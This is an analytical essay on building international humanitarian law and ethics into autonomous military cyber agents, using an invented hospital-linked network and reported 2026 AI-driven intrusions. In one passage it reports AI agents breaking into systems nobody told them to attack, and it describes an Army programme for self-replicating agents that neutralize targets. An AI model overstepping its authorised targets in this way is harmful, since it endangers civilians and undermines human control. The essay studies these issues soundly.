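# Building legal and ethical compliance into autonomous military cyber systems

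## What do autonomous military cyber systems decide?

Autonomous military cyber systems are computer programs that armed forces use, or plan to use, to defend and attack computer networks without a person directing each step. The simplest follow a few fixed rules. A firewall, for instance, checks traffic at the edge of a network and blocks whatever its rules forbid. The newest use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write commands and code. These systems can carry out long tasks without being given the steps in advance. Armed forces want autonomous systems largely for their speed, since some attacks require a response within milliseconds, but also because people skilled at defending networks are scarce.

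States accept that international law governs their cyber operations and their use of autonomous weapons. The law binds people and states, not software, so people must ensure that a program running on its own stays within it. One way, called compliance by design, is to build legal and ethical requirements into the system, its interfaces and its permissions, so that compliance does not depend only on the user's care. How much this approach can achieve depends on how much the software decides, and at what point.

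### Autonomy, automation and AI

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out tasks through computer networks without a person controlling it in real time. This deliberately wide definition is similar to the one Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) adopt in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a collection of essays from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. They stress that autonomy comes in degrees and belongs to particular functions of a system. For example, a program may search for targets unsupervised but need a person's approval before it damages one.

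Software "decides" something, in a limited sense, when its output settles which option takes effect and no person has to confirm it. This doesn't require intelligence, and the word doesn't imply that the software has a will or understanding. Tim McFarland's chapter on autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume gives the example of an imaginary cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database. Its only instruction is to connect to and damage any system on the network that matches the description, and to keep searching if a system doesn't match. The developers chose the targets when they wrote the description, although the weapon appears to an onlooker to choose them itself. The program applies the developers' choice later, when they are no longer there to reconsider it.

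AI without autonomy is just as ordinary. A language model might read a day's logs, rank the alarms and draft a response to each, but if an analyst has to approve every response, the model only advises. (An adviser has influence, of course. An analyst who sees only the top ten alarms will not act on the eleventh.)

Writers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. One popular scheme uses "automatic" for simple devices with preset reactions, "automated" for systems with longer sets of rules, and "autonomous" for systems with some further quality, which may be adaptability, a certain complexity, or independence from the operator, depending on the author. McFarland rejects any sharp line and sees only degrees of self-management, starting with the thermostat. McFarland suggests that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot reasonably foresee the exact sequence of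 steps it will take. In another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, the computer scientist Tanel Tammet replies that this is true of most non-trivial automated systems, since almost all of them contain bugs and nobody can predict all the data they will receive. Tammet seems right that the test does not divide programs into two distinct groups. It is still useful because it draws attention to how much of a program's behaviour somebody could examine before it ran, which is what matters for compliance.

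That share shrinks as the methods become more adaptive. Anyone with the source code can read a fixed rule. Some computer worms rewrite their own code to evade detection while keeping the same function, so the running code may differ from the code somebody inspected. A program that learns from examples arrives at a rule that nobody wrote, and if it keeps learning in operation, it may follow a different rule from the one its developers tested. McFarland argues that people still exercise a form of control over such a program, in advance instead of in real time, because they chose the learning process and its purpose. This is a sensible account of who should answer for the results, but it is less reassuring about what those people can foresee, because choosing how a program learns gives them much less control than writing its instructions.

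### An invented network

This example and its figures are invented. An agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, defends a military logistics network of 10,000 machines, some of which also serve a hospital. The agent raises 109 alarms a day, or about one every 13 minutes. It can respond by recording an event, isolating a machine from the rest of the network, blocking an outside address, or sending commands to a machine outside the network.

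Suppose one machine starts sending large amounts of data in the middle of the night to an outside address it has never contacted.

### The decision cycle

When handling such an event, the agent observes it, identifies it, chooses a response, acts and assesses the result. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a NATO research group's design, AICA, that divides the work similarly. AICA has separate functions for sensing the state of the system, planning and selecting actions, negotiating with other agents, carrying out the actions, and learning.

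Observation already involves selection. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop in Prague, lists what an agent could draw on: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor load, the operating system's records of program activity, and high-level information such as the current mission. Storing all traffic in full is often impractical, so the software may keep only summaries of some of it. Intrusion detectors produce so many alerts that, as Tammet explains, defenders use other software to filter out most of them as harmless. No analyst is likely to look at the discarded alerts again. In the invented network, the agent detects the unusual traffic, but it can tell that the machine belongs to the hospital only if somebody gave it that information.

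Next the software labels what it has observed. It can compare the event with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, or look for abnormal behaviour. Signatures were by far the more common method when Kott and colleagues wrote, although they produce false alarms and are limited by what defenders already know about attacks. The traffic from the invented machine might be a theft of shipping records or a new backup service that nobody told the security team about. An offensive program does the same when it compares a machine it has found with the description of its target. The later steps all start from this label, so a mistake here affects every one of them.

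When people speak of a machine deciding, they usually mean that it chooses a response. In AICA, a planner draws on a stock of possible responses and proposes one or more plans. A selector then compares them with the agent's goals and the constraints on execution, removes the parts that do not fit, and adds preparatory or precautionary steps. Kott allows the agent to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules when there is too little time for this process, so even an elaborate agent may behave much like McFarland's one-line weapon when time is shortest. The agent on the logistics network chooses among its four responses. Isolating the machine would stop a theft at once but might also cut a ward off from its patients' records. The software can weigh that second effect only if its designers gave it a way to represent a ward and to measure the harm of losing the records.

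Acting involves smaller decisions about order, timing and what to do when a step fails. AICA's execution function monitors each action and adjusts the action or the plan if the status is anything other than "done". Some actions, such as deleting software or shutting down a process, are destructive. Before acting, the agent may consult other agents or a command centre and agree on a joint plan, if it can reach them without revealing its presence to the intruder.

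Finally, the software assesses what happened. The invented agent checks whether the outgoing traffic has stopped or moved to a new address. If it has moved, the agent starts the cycle again. In AICA, the learning function also compares goals with achievements and adds the result to the agent's knowledge, so the measure of success affects the next choice. If the invented agent measured only whether suspicious traffic had ended, it would count isolating a hospital machine as a complete success and be more likely to do it again.

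### Defence, active defence and offence

It also matters whose computer an action changes. Defence inside one's own network changes only machines that the defender runs. Active defence is a defensive response that affects computers outside that network. Its strongest form is "hack-back", which means breaking into the attacker's machine to disable it. Offence is an operation that a force starts against someone else's systems for its own purposes, rather than in response to a particular intrusion.

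Three of the hypothetical agent's four responses are defence inside its own network. Blocking an outside address is one of them because it changes the defender's own firewall, even though it may affect someone elsewhere. The fourth response, sending commands to an outside machine, is active defence.

Other writers use "active" more loosely, which can mislead. Kott describes AICA as "a doer, not merely a watcher", but *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) allows the agent to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. It therefore remains a system for defence inside one's own network. It can copy itself to another machine only in exceptional, specified conditions, and only between friendly computers. Honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders by looking valuable, also count as internal defence when they sit on the defender's own network,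 although Tammet places them in a grey zone.

Liivoja and Väljataga argue that defence often gives software harder legal decisions than offence does. Armed forces generally build an offensive tool for a single operation, so lawyers can study the target and the expected effects in some detail beforehand. A defensive system that reaches into an adversary's network has to identify the threat, trace its source, and choose how and when to respond, all against an attacker who may have been unknown the day before. Tammet notes that, in practice, defenders often do not know whom to hit back at because there are so many possible attackers. Liivoja and Väljataga's argument is good as long as offensive tools remain custom-made.

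### From contest machines to language-model agents

In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked and defended software with no human players. Each entrant, called a "cyber reasoning system", searched for flaws in compiled programs, repaired those in its own software and exploited those in its rivals'. A system named Mayhem won. McFarland reports that its developers later listed the strategic choices such systems had made: which programs to patch and with which patch, which teams to attack and how, and where to spend limited resources. The systems had thus gone through the whole decision cycle against opponents that were doing the same. However, the opponents were set in advance, and no hospitals depended on the machines used in the contest.

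Everyday practice lagged well behind, and in 2021 Tammet described cyber defence as still mostly semi-automated. Programs scanned for weaknesses, gathered logs and raised alerts, but stopping an attack was slow, mostly manual work. Tammet judged that more autonomous tools based on AI were not yet mature enough for wide use.

NATO's researchers had meanwhile started from a problem that people could not solve by working faster. They imagined a military vehicle with malware in its computers, its radio links jammed or falsified, and no expert on board. A distant security centre cannot help such a vehicle, so the defending agent has to run on board. The research group worked on AICA from 2016 to 2020 and took the agent's surroundings into account from the start. Kott and colleagues described a range of possible agents, from preprogrammed ones that answer specified events with preset actions to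 intelligent ones that plan and learn. A sophisticated agent needs power, computing capacity and connections, which can be available in a building but are scarce on a vehicle or a missile.

In 2018 Kott, who chaired the group, judged that an agent able to cope with a real battlefield was beyond the AI available then. A later prototype, AICAproto21, responded to signs of an attack with a defensive action, a much simpler task than defending a vehicle in combat. Kott also acknowledges that an agent that can delete software may break the computer it protects or corrupt important data, and that nothing can guarantee otherwise. Users have to weigh that risk against the losses they would suffer if the agent did nothing. On a network that serves a hospital, patients would bear part of the risk whether or not the agent acted.

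In a language-model agent, a surrounding program gives the model a goal and a report of the current situation. The model writes the next command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. One model can do the identifying, the choosing and the assessing. AICA's designers could in principle review every action available to their planner, whereas a language model can write any command that its tools and permissions allow.

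Several reports in 2026 described such agents in real intrusions. In July, *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that researchers had found AI identifying security flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions. By September, Google's threat analysts had observed agents running complex intrusions without continuous human supervision, according to *גוגל* (קאהאן, 2026). In November, Google announced what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, as reported in *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (Інше ТВ, 2026). Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to compare software before and after each security update, find the weakness that the update repaired, and write code to exploit it. Their targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The September and November claims are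 compatible if people still intervened occasionally in the earlier cases, which is another reason to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Google did not say that the November hackers worked for any armed force.

Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) mentions breaches at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in Australian government computers. These cases are relevant to military use because military operators also set a goal and let the agent choose the steps.

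The agents' capability is harder to determine than these reports suggest. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that researchers at Claroty, an Israeli company that sells security for industrial systems, used AI to reproduce about half a year's research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes. Reproducing a known result is easier than reaching it first. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports a claim by the head of the command, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The claim rests on his account, not on a published test. Both figures measure only speed, and a defender of the invented network would also want to know how often an agent mistakes a backup for a theft.

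### What is known of military use

Every modern armed force at war presumably runs firewalls and intrusion blockers, so under the wide definition, autonomous cyber capabilities are already present in armed conflict. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an armed force's agent chose its own targets and attacked them during an armed conflict. Stuxnet, the worm that disabled centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, ran without real-time instructions from its makers, but outside an open war. Armed forces seldom describe their cyber operations, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have occurred.

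The closest reports concern Iran, whose hackers have stepped up attacks on industrial systems since war broke out between Iran and the United States. In December, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported evidence that they were using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. According to ynet's account of the report, CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had built AI models into its attack infrastructure. Researchers also saw possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, a language model from Anthropic, but they have not shown that the model took part in the attacks. In JNS's *Israeli cyber chief* (2026), the head of Israel's cyber directorate said only that Iran was trying to use AI for cyberattacks. This evidence is consistent with an autonomous agent, but equally consistent with a model that explained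 an unfamiliar cooling system to a human hacker, which would not count as an autonomous cyber capability.

American plans are better documented than Iranian practice. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency have set up a task force to put commercial AI models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Army Cyber Command already assigns AI agents to defensive and offensive work, though MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes its commander as saying that a person remains in the loop for all of it.

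Another Army project would leave many more decisions to the software. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors for a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that find their own way through a network and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. Operators could set initial triggers for what and where to attack. Help Net Security describes a scenario for vendors in which an agent starts on a single laptop, finds other possible targets on the same network by itself, and makes versions of itself to suit each kind of device. Outside experts warned that such agents might pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to their targets.

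It is not publicly known whether the programme has produced a working tool. If it produces one, the Army will have an offensive system it can use against many networks, including some its lawyers have never studied. The advantage that Liivoja and Väljataga saw in custom-made weapons will then be much smaller.

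## What must such a system comply with?

In an armed conflict, most of the limits on an autonomous cyber agent come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties fight. Separate rules on sovereignty, countermeasures and self-defence determine whether a state may act against another. Ethical requirements go further than the law, and some armed forces have published their own principles.

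### Four duties

IHL protects civilians from the fighting mainly through the duties of distinction, proportionality, precautions and constant care. These duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that they are also customary law. They therefore bind states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

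The rule of distinction allows a party to direct its operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A server that an enemy uses to direct its artillery qualifies, unlike one that holds school timetables. The protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

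The Viasat attack shows how a cyber operation can break this rule. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, malware called AcidRain erased modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used for command. Nearly 9,000 customers of a French internet provider also lost service, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. More than 20 governments attributed the malware to Russia. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, calls the attack indiscriminate in *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. AcidRain apparently erased vulnerable modems regardless of who owned them, which supports her view more strongly than the civilian harm does. An attack properly aimed at a military objective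 may also harm civilians, so that harm alone would not prove the attack was indiscriminate.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both are forecasts, and the legal test is what the planners could reasonably expect beforehand. Ukrainian officials say the Viasat attack had no tactical effect because their forces had other links ready, but that outcome doesn't decide whether the attack was proportionate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of this body of law, includes indirect effects in the assessment. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) states that planners must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm to people who rely on the infrastructure. For example, somebody planning to disable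 a power substation would have to find out which water pumps it feeds.

The duty of precautions requires planners, before and during an attack, to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if they come to expect excessive harm. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In a cyber operation, this could mean mapping the network first, or suspending a service instead of wiping its disks.

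*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) proposes four kinds of precaution for autonomous agents. A state should map an adversary's network in advance, have other systems monitor the agent, help repair the damage it causes, and regularly review its performance in the field. Margulies would let repairs reduce the civilian harm that counts against an attack. That is reasonable only for repairs the planners could foresee when they launched the attack, because the legal test is based on expected harm. Repairs also can't undo some harm, such as the death of a patient during an outage.

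Constant care is the broadest and vaguest duty. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations, including those that involve no attack. An agent that only maps a network might crash an old industrial controller by scanning it too fast, so constant care could require a slower scan.

### Why the word "attack" matters

Proportionality and most of the detailed precautions apply only to attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A defensive agent can therefore carry out an attack. On the invented logistics network, the agent's internal responses are not violence against an adversary, but its commands to an outside machine could be an attack if they did enough damage. It makes no legal difference whether a person or a model wrote those commands. In the Lieber Institute's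 *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a panel of lawyers concluded that an operation's consequences determine whether it is an attack.

Below that threshold, constant care still applies. Distinction should apply too, because the protocol requires parties to direct all their operations, not just attacks, against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic follow this reading when they set out the rules, but in a worked example they treat constant care as the main remaining limit. It is safer to build the system to apply both rules.

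Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, judge that operations below the threshold make up a significant share of cyber operations in armed conflict, and describe US legal guidance on them as thin and ambiguous. They also expect lawyers with less cyber experience to handle more of this work, and recall a 2017 exercise in which the only lawyer advising a corps-level operations centre had graduated less than a year earlier. Built-in rules could help such a lawyer if somebody has already settled what the rules are.

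### Does switching something off damage it?

The main dispute is whether an operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack. The best-known guidance is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which gives an international group of experts' views on how the law applies to cyber operations. It is not binding, and the experts disagreed on this point. Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), arranges five possible positions on a scale. Nobody publicly defends the position that a cyber operation can never be an attack, but the other four all have support.

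| Expected result that makes an operation an attack | Some of those who accept it |
|---|---|
| Injury, death or physical damage | All the Tallinn experts; Denmark and Israel, which go no further |
| Loss of function that requires new physical components | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Loss of function without physical damage | A minority of the Tallinn experts; the ICRC; France and Japan |
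| Corruption or destruction of data alone | Germany; Pakistan, for data essential to critical infrastructure |

By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 of them mention the meaning of "attack". Twelve read it widely, to include some loss of function, six read it narrowly, and six leave the matter open. These counts depend partly on interpretation. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic class this as a narrow reading, but *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference entry from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), classes it as wide. The United States instead considers whether the same effects, if caused by physical means, would count as a use of force.

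France's and Israel's definitions of an attack differ greatly in practice. France counts a cyber operation as an attack if it stops the target from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Israel counts a loss of function only if it results from physical damage or is part of a chain of events leading to physical damage, for example when a power cut at a military airfield is expected to make an aircraft crash.

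Supporters of the narrow reading rely on the protocol's word "violence", which has long meant physical force, while supporters of the wide reading point to the protocol's purpose. Few known cyber operations have caused physical damage, but the ICRC has seen operations in recent conflicts cut power to hundreds of thousands of people. If such operations are not attacks, the detailed rules that protect civilians from attack will seldom apply to cyber operations.

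The wide reading seems unlikely to do much to discourage armed forces from switching off what they would otherwise bomb. An attack on a military objective can be lawful, and the duty of precautions favours a reversible method over a destructive one. States would, however, lose some of their freedom to switch off civilian systems.

The December 2023 cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, is hard to classify. It cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. It was an attack under the French reading, but under the Israeli one only if physical harm was to be expected, perhaps to people who missed an alert. Ukraine's defence ministry has been developing an internal Green Paper whose threshold for an attack includes loss of function serious enough to require new components. Zavorotko presents this as a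 middle position between the Tallinn majority and the wide reading. But Liivoja explains that most of the Tallinn experts already regarded the need for new components as damage, so the ministry has in effect adopted their view. Zavorotko thinks the Kyivstar operation plausibly meets this standard but does not say which components needed replacing or whether anyone was hurt.

### Data and shared infrastructure

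States are similarly divided over whether data is an "object". If it is, civilian records have the protection of civilian objects, and deleting them counts as damage. Only 11 states addressed the question in the positions that Biggio and Kastelic examined. Seven treat data as an object, at least in part, and two want further study. Denmark and Israel do not treat it as an object because they hold the traditional view that objects are visible and tangible, but they accept that deleting data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical or tax records, unprotected would defeat the law's purpose.

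Biggio and Kastelic test the two readings on an imaginary operation. An armed force plans to release malware into the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One runs military simulations and the other stores social security records. If the planners expect fires, the operation counts as an attack under both readings. If they expect only lost data, it counts as an attack only under the wide reading.

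The dispute also affects which harms a planner has to count. Even if fires are certain, on the narrow reading the proportionality assessment includes only injuries and damage to buildings and equipment. The erased social security records count only on the wide reading. A designer who writes a rule such as "estimate the civilian damage" therefore takes a side in the dispute, perhaps without noticing.

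The wide reading can also give planners a more precise target. If files are objects, the military files can be the objective instead of the servers or the building. Planners may then have to delete those files rather than attack the building, if deleting them brings a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

When armed forces and civilians share infrastructure, an attacker must decide how finely to divide the target. A company's data centre is a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if an army runs its targeting software there, even if banks and clinics use the same building. An attack on it must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions. The ICRC wants states to separate military from civilian services where feasible. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, Costa Rica would divide shared cyber infrastructure into the smallest practical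 parts and judge whether each is a military objective.

This approach suits software, which can sometimes disable a single account where a bomb would destroy the building. It also requires detailed knowledge of the target. An enemy attacking the invented logistics network might correctly identify the shipping database as a military objective and the hospital's records as protected, then shut down a login server that both depend on.

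Hospitals and other medical units have special protection, so parties to a conflict must respect and protect them even from cyber operations below the threshold of attack. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem" to mark medical systems as protected, as a red cross marks an ambulance. The NATO centre's Crossed Swords exercise tested a version in 2025. Liivoja notes that the emblem must let an attacker check for it without being detected, and let the owner switch it off when it becomes a risk. Only medical services that IHL already entitles to the physical emblem could use it, which excludes many clinics and most humanitarian organisations. An agent that finds the emblem has a clear reason to stop, but the emblem's absence is only weak evidence that a system is unprotected.

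None of these disputes was close to being settled in 2025 or 2026. Colombia and Slovenia published positions in 2025 that favour the wide reading. A UN working group finished that year without agreeing on how IHL applies, and a permanent UN forum took over in 2026. Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026) that states prefer to keep the law unclear because they value operations that weaken an enemy's civilian services without plainly breaking a rule. He also expects AI to make it harder for states to stay vague internally. A state that programs legal limits into fast-acting software has to decide what those limits are, even if it never publishes them.

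### What ethics asks beyond the law

Just war theory is the older philosophical tradition about when war is justified and how people may fight it. Its principles of discrimination and proportionality, which govern conduct in war, closely resemble the legal duties, which partly grew out of them. The theory also requires a war to have a just cause and be a last resort. Cheap, bloodless cyber operations may tempt leaders to use force sooner, and no limit inside the software can prevent that.

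The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo argued in *Just Information Warfare* (2016) that just war theory is necessary but not sufficient for information warfare, because it was developed with bloodshed and physical destruction in mind. She would combine it with information ethics, which gives some moral weight to information and the systems that hold it as well as to people. It is enough for a designer to count serious harm to people however it is caused, including by the loss of a pension record, without accepting that a database has moral standing.

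Much of that harm falls outside IHL. In March 2020 an attack on Brno University Hospital in the Czech Republic shut down all its computers, and the hospital had to postpone operations and turn patients away. Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri discuss the case in their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume. IHL did not apply because there was no armed conflict, but the moral objection is the same as it would be in war.

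Privacy is another gap, because copying data neither corrupts nor destroys it, so theft alone is not an attack even on the widest of the four readings. In 2022 intruders gained access to the ICRC's records of missing people, detainees and children separated from their families. A warring party could use such records to do these people great harm. Privacy can also conflict with distinction. Trusilo and Burri describe DeepLocker, malware that IBM researchers demonstrated in 2018, which stays hidden until it recognises its target by face, voice or location. A weapon built this way might select its target very accurately, but it would have to watch and listen to other people to find it.

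The law on deception can also permit harmful acts. IHL permits ruses such as decoys and forbids perfidy, which includes feigning protected status to kill or injure an enemy. Malware disguised as a routine software update may be lawful under these rules. But if people come to suspect that updates contain malware, some, most of whom will have no part in the conflict, will stop installing them, and their computers will be easier for criminals to break into.

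Trusilo and Burri want a systematic way to find such problems. They start from a checklist of 37 aspects that they and colleagues developed for robots, and ask what has to change for software. One of their measures of autonomy is a robot's independence from outside power, which doesn't apply to a program that runs on other people's machines. For software, mobility means movement through a network. Software can also copy itself at no extra cost, and it may be unclear where one system ends and another begins. The designer of a self-spreading program may not be able to list what it might touch, as a robot's designer usually can. The checklist can prompt the designer to consider, before release, how much spread is acceptable, but the designer still has to decide.

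### Official principles

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. *It's Time to Take Seriously the Machine Ethics*, an article by US Navy officer Michael Hanna for the military technology association AFCEA, sets them out. The principles differ greatly in how much guidance they give designers.

"Governable" is the most concrete of the five principles. A system must be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or an automatic mechanism must be able to disengage it if it behaves in unintended ways, so it needs at least a working stop function. "Reliable" requires a well-defined domain of use and testing within it, so the designer has to write down where the agent is meant to run. "Traceable" requires methods, data sources and documentation that experts can audit. "Equitable" requires steps against unintended bias that could harm people, which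 might mean checking whether an intrusion detector wrongly flags traffic from one country more often than from others. "Responsible" requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment", but doesn't specify who those people are or what level is appropriate.

These principles apply to every kind of AI in the department, from payroll to weapons, and none of them defines which targets are lawful. A separate US directive on autonomy in weapons is more specific, but Trusilo and Burri point out that its 2012 and 2017 versions expressly excluded cyberspace.

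The UK's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, published a shorter list in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Its operations are to be accountable, precise and calibrated. The list concerns operations rather than AI and is closer to the IHL duties. A designer could take "precise" as a reason to limit targets and timing, "calibrated" as a reason to estimate and restrict effects, and "accountable" as a reason to record who approved what. But the list gives no figures for these and barely covers how software should behave when an operation departs from its plan. The American principles are stronger there, so a British designer would also need something like "governable".

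*Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo et al., 2021) starts with whether a force should use AI for a given task at all, which neither list covers. Its first principle is that uses of AI must be justified and that people must be able to override them. For a cyber agent, this means somebody should first explain why a person or a simpler program could not do the job.

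### Facts and judgements

Designers can most usefully sort these requirements by whether software can check them as facts or a person has to weigh them, though most have elements of both.

| Requirement | Facts to check | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the machine on the approved target list? Does it carry a digital emblem? | Would disabling it bring a definite military advantage now? |
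| Proportionality | Which known services depend on it? How long should the outage last? | Would the civilian harm be excessive? |
| Precautions | Has the agent verified the target? Is a reversible method available? | Was anything more feasible? |
| Constant care | Is the agent within its limits on speed and spread? | Are those limits careful enough? |
| Privacy and trust | What data did the agent copy? Did it pose as an update service? | Does the purpose justify the intrusion or the deception? |
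| Ability to stop | Does the stop command work? | When should somebody use it? |

The facts in the middle column are less reliable than they look. A target list records an earlier judgement, and a machine that was a military objective on Monday may be serving a clinic by Thursday. A list of dependent services includes only the ones that somebody has discovered.

Ranking the requirements does not remove the need for judgement either. Hanna adapts Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for a cyber defence agent, whose priorities are to prevent injury, then obey orders, then protect critical services. Hanna uses these laws to expose dilemmas, and one could arise in the invented network. If isolating a hospital machine might injure one patient and leaving it connected might injure another, the first law forbids both choices, so somebody has to compare how likely and how serious the two injuries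 are.

The state's legal authorities have to set the threshold of attack before anyone writes the code, because it depends on which reading of the law they choose. It fits neither column because no sensor can detect whether loss of function counts as damage, and a commander cannot sensibly decide that afresh for each operation. The lawyers who review new weapons under Article 36 of the protocol will need the same answer. If allies choose different readings, two agents on a joint operation may treat the same outage under different rules. Allies who want to share a tool could build in the widest reading of "attack", but they would have to give up some operations that allies with narrower readings consider lawful.

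## Which decisions should people keep, and can they keep them at machine speed?

People have good reason to keep the decisions that weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but they can make many of these before an operation starts. They have less reason to keep decisions that only establish facts, if software has proved more accurate at making them. The practical difficulty is time, because an intrusion can spread through a network before anyone finishes reading the first alarm, and a hurried approval may add very little.

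### Why proportionality may need a person

A common argument is that people, not software, must decide whether an attack is proportionate and what to do when a target's status is in doubt. The philosopher Peter Asaro made an early version of this argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012).

Additional Protocol I places the duty of proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If they doubt whether a school or another normally civilian object is being used to support the enemy's military action, they must presume that it isn't. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm or for "doubt", so somebody has to judge what both words mean in each case.

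The next premise is that applying them means weighing things that have no common unit, such as six hours without hospital appointments against a day's delay to an ammunition convoy. The result also depends on circumstances that nobody can list in full, including whether the convoy still matters to the battle. The usual legal test fits this premise because it is based on what a reasonable commander would conclude rather than on a formula.

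The argument's next claim, that software cannot do this weighing, is less secure. If it means that software would get the answer wrong, it is a claim about present technology. A language model can already write a fluent assessment of proportionality, and one may some day agree with experienced commanders as often as they agree with each other. The claim will last longer if it means that an output, however good, is not a judgement until somebody takes responsibility for it. Unlike a model, a commander who approves an attack has to answer for it afterwards.

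On that reading, no attack may go ahead unless a person has judged it proportionate. But the argument does not specify when the person must make that judgment.

### Judging in advance

Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, replied to such critics in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that people could set cautious thresholds beforehand. A commander might judge that disabling a port's military scheduling server for up to six hours at night is worth the loss of civilian ferry bookings, but that a longer outage is not. The agent would then apply the limits on target and time without weighing civilian harm against military advantage itself.

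Several states took this view in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The last session on a draft text ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A machine-made transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the British delegate saying that people judge the expected effects and apply that judgement through "measures of control". Israel's delegate said that people could exercise judgement in designing a system, planning the mission and deciding to activate the system.

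They are right about the law, because someone has to assess the expected harm before the attack anyway. An artillery officer cannot call back a shell in flight, but is still considered to have exercised judgment before firing it.

But a judgement made beforehand goes out of date. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that a machine could apply proportionality only if people kept it constantly informed of military plans and operations, because the advantage of hitting a target depends on them. The expected harm to civilians changes too. If the ferries start carrying evacuees at midnight, the commander's comparison is out of date, but an agent that checks only the server and the clock will continue the operation.

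The judgement also gets weaker as the permission gets broader. Suppose the commander of the invented logistics network lets its agent isolate any infected machine for up to 15 minutes. The commander was probably thinking of machines like a spare laptop, but the permission also covers the machine that shows nurses their patients' drug doses, which the commander may never have heard of.

A numerical limit on doubt is even harder to set. Suppose the agent may act only if it is at least 95 per cent confident, and it acts 20 times a day. If its confidence is accurate and every case falls exactly at the threshold, it will be wrong once a day on average. Needlessly isolating a spare laptop is tolerable, but needlessly isolating a machine on a hospital ward may not be. The right threshold depends on what a mistake would do, so choosing it takes the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

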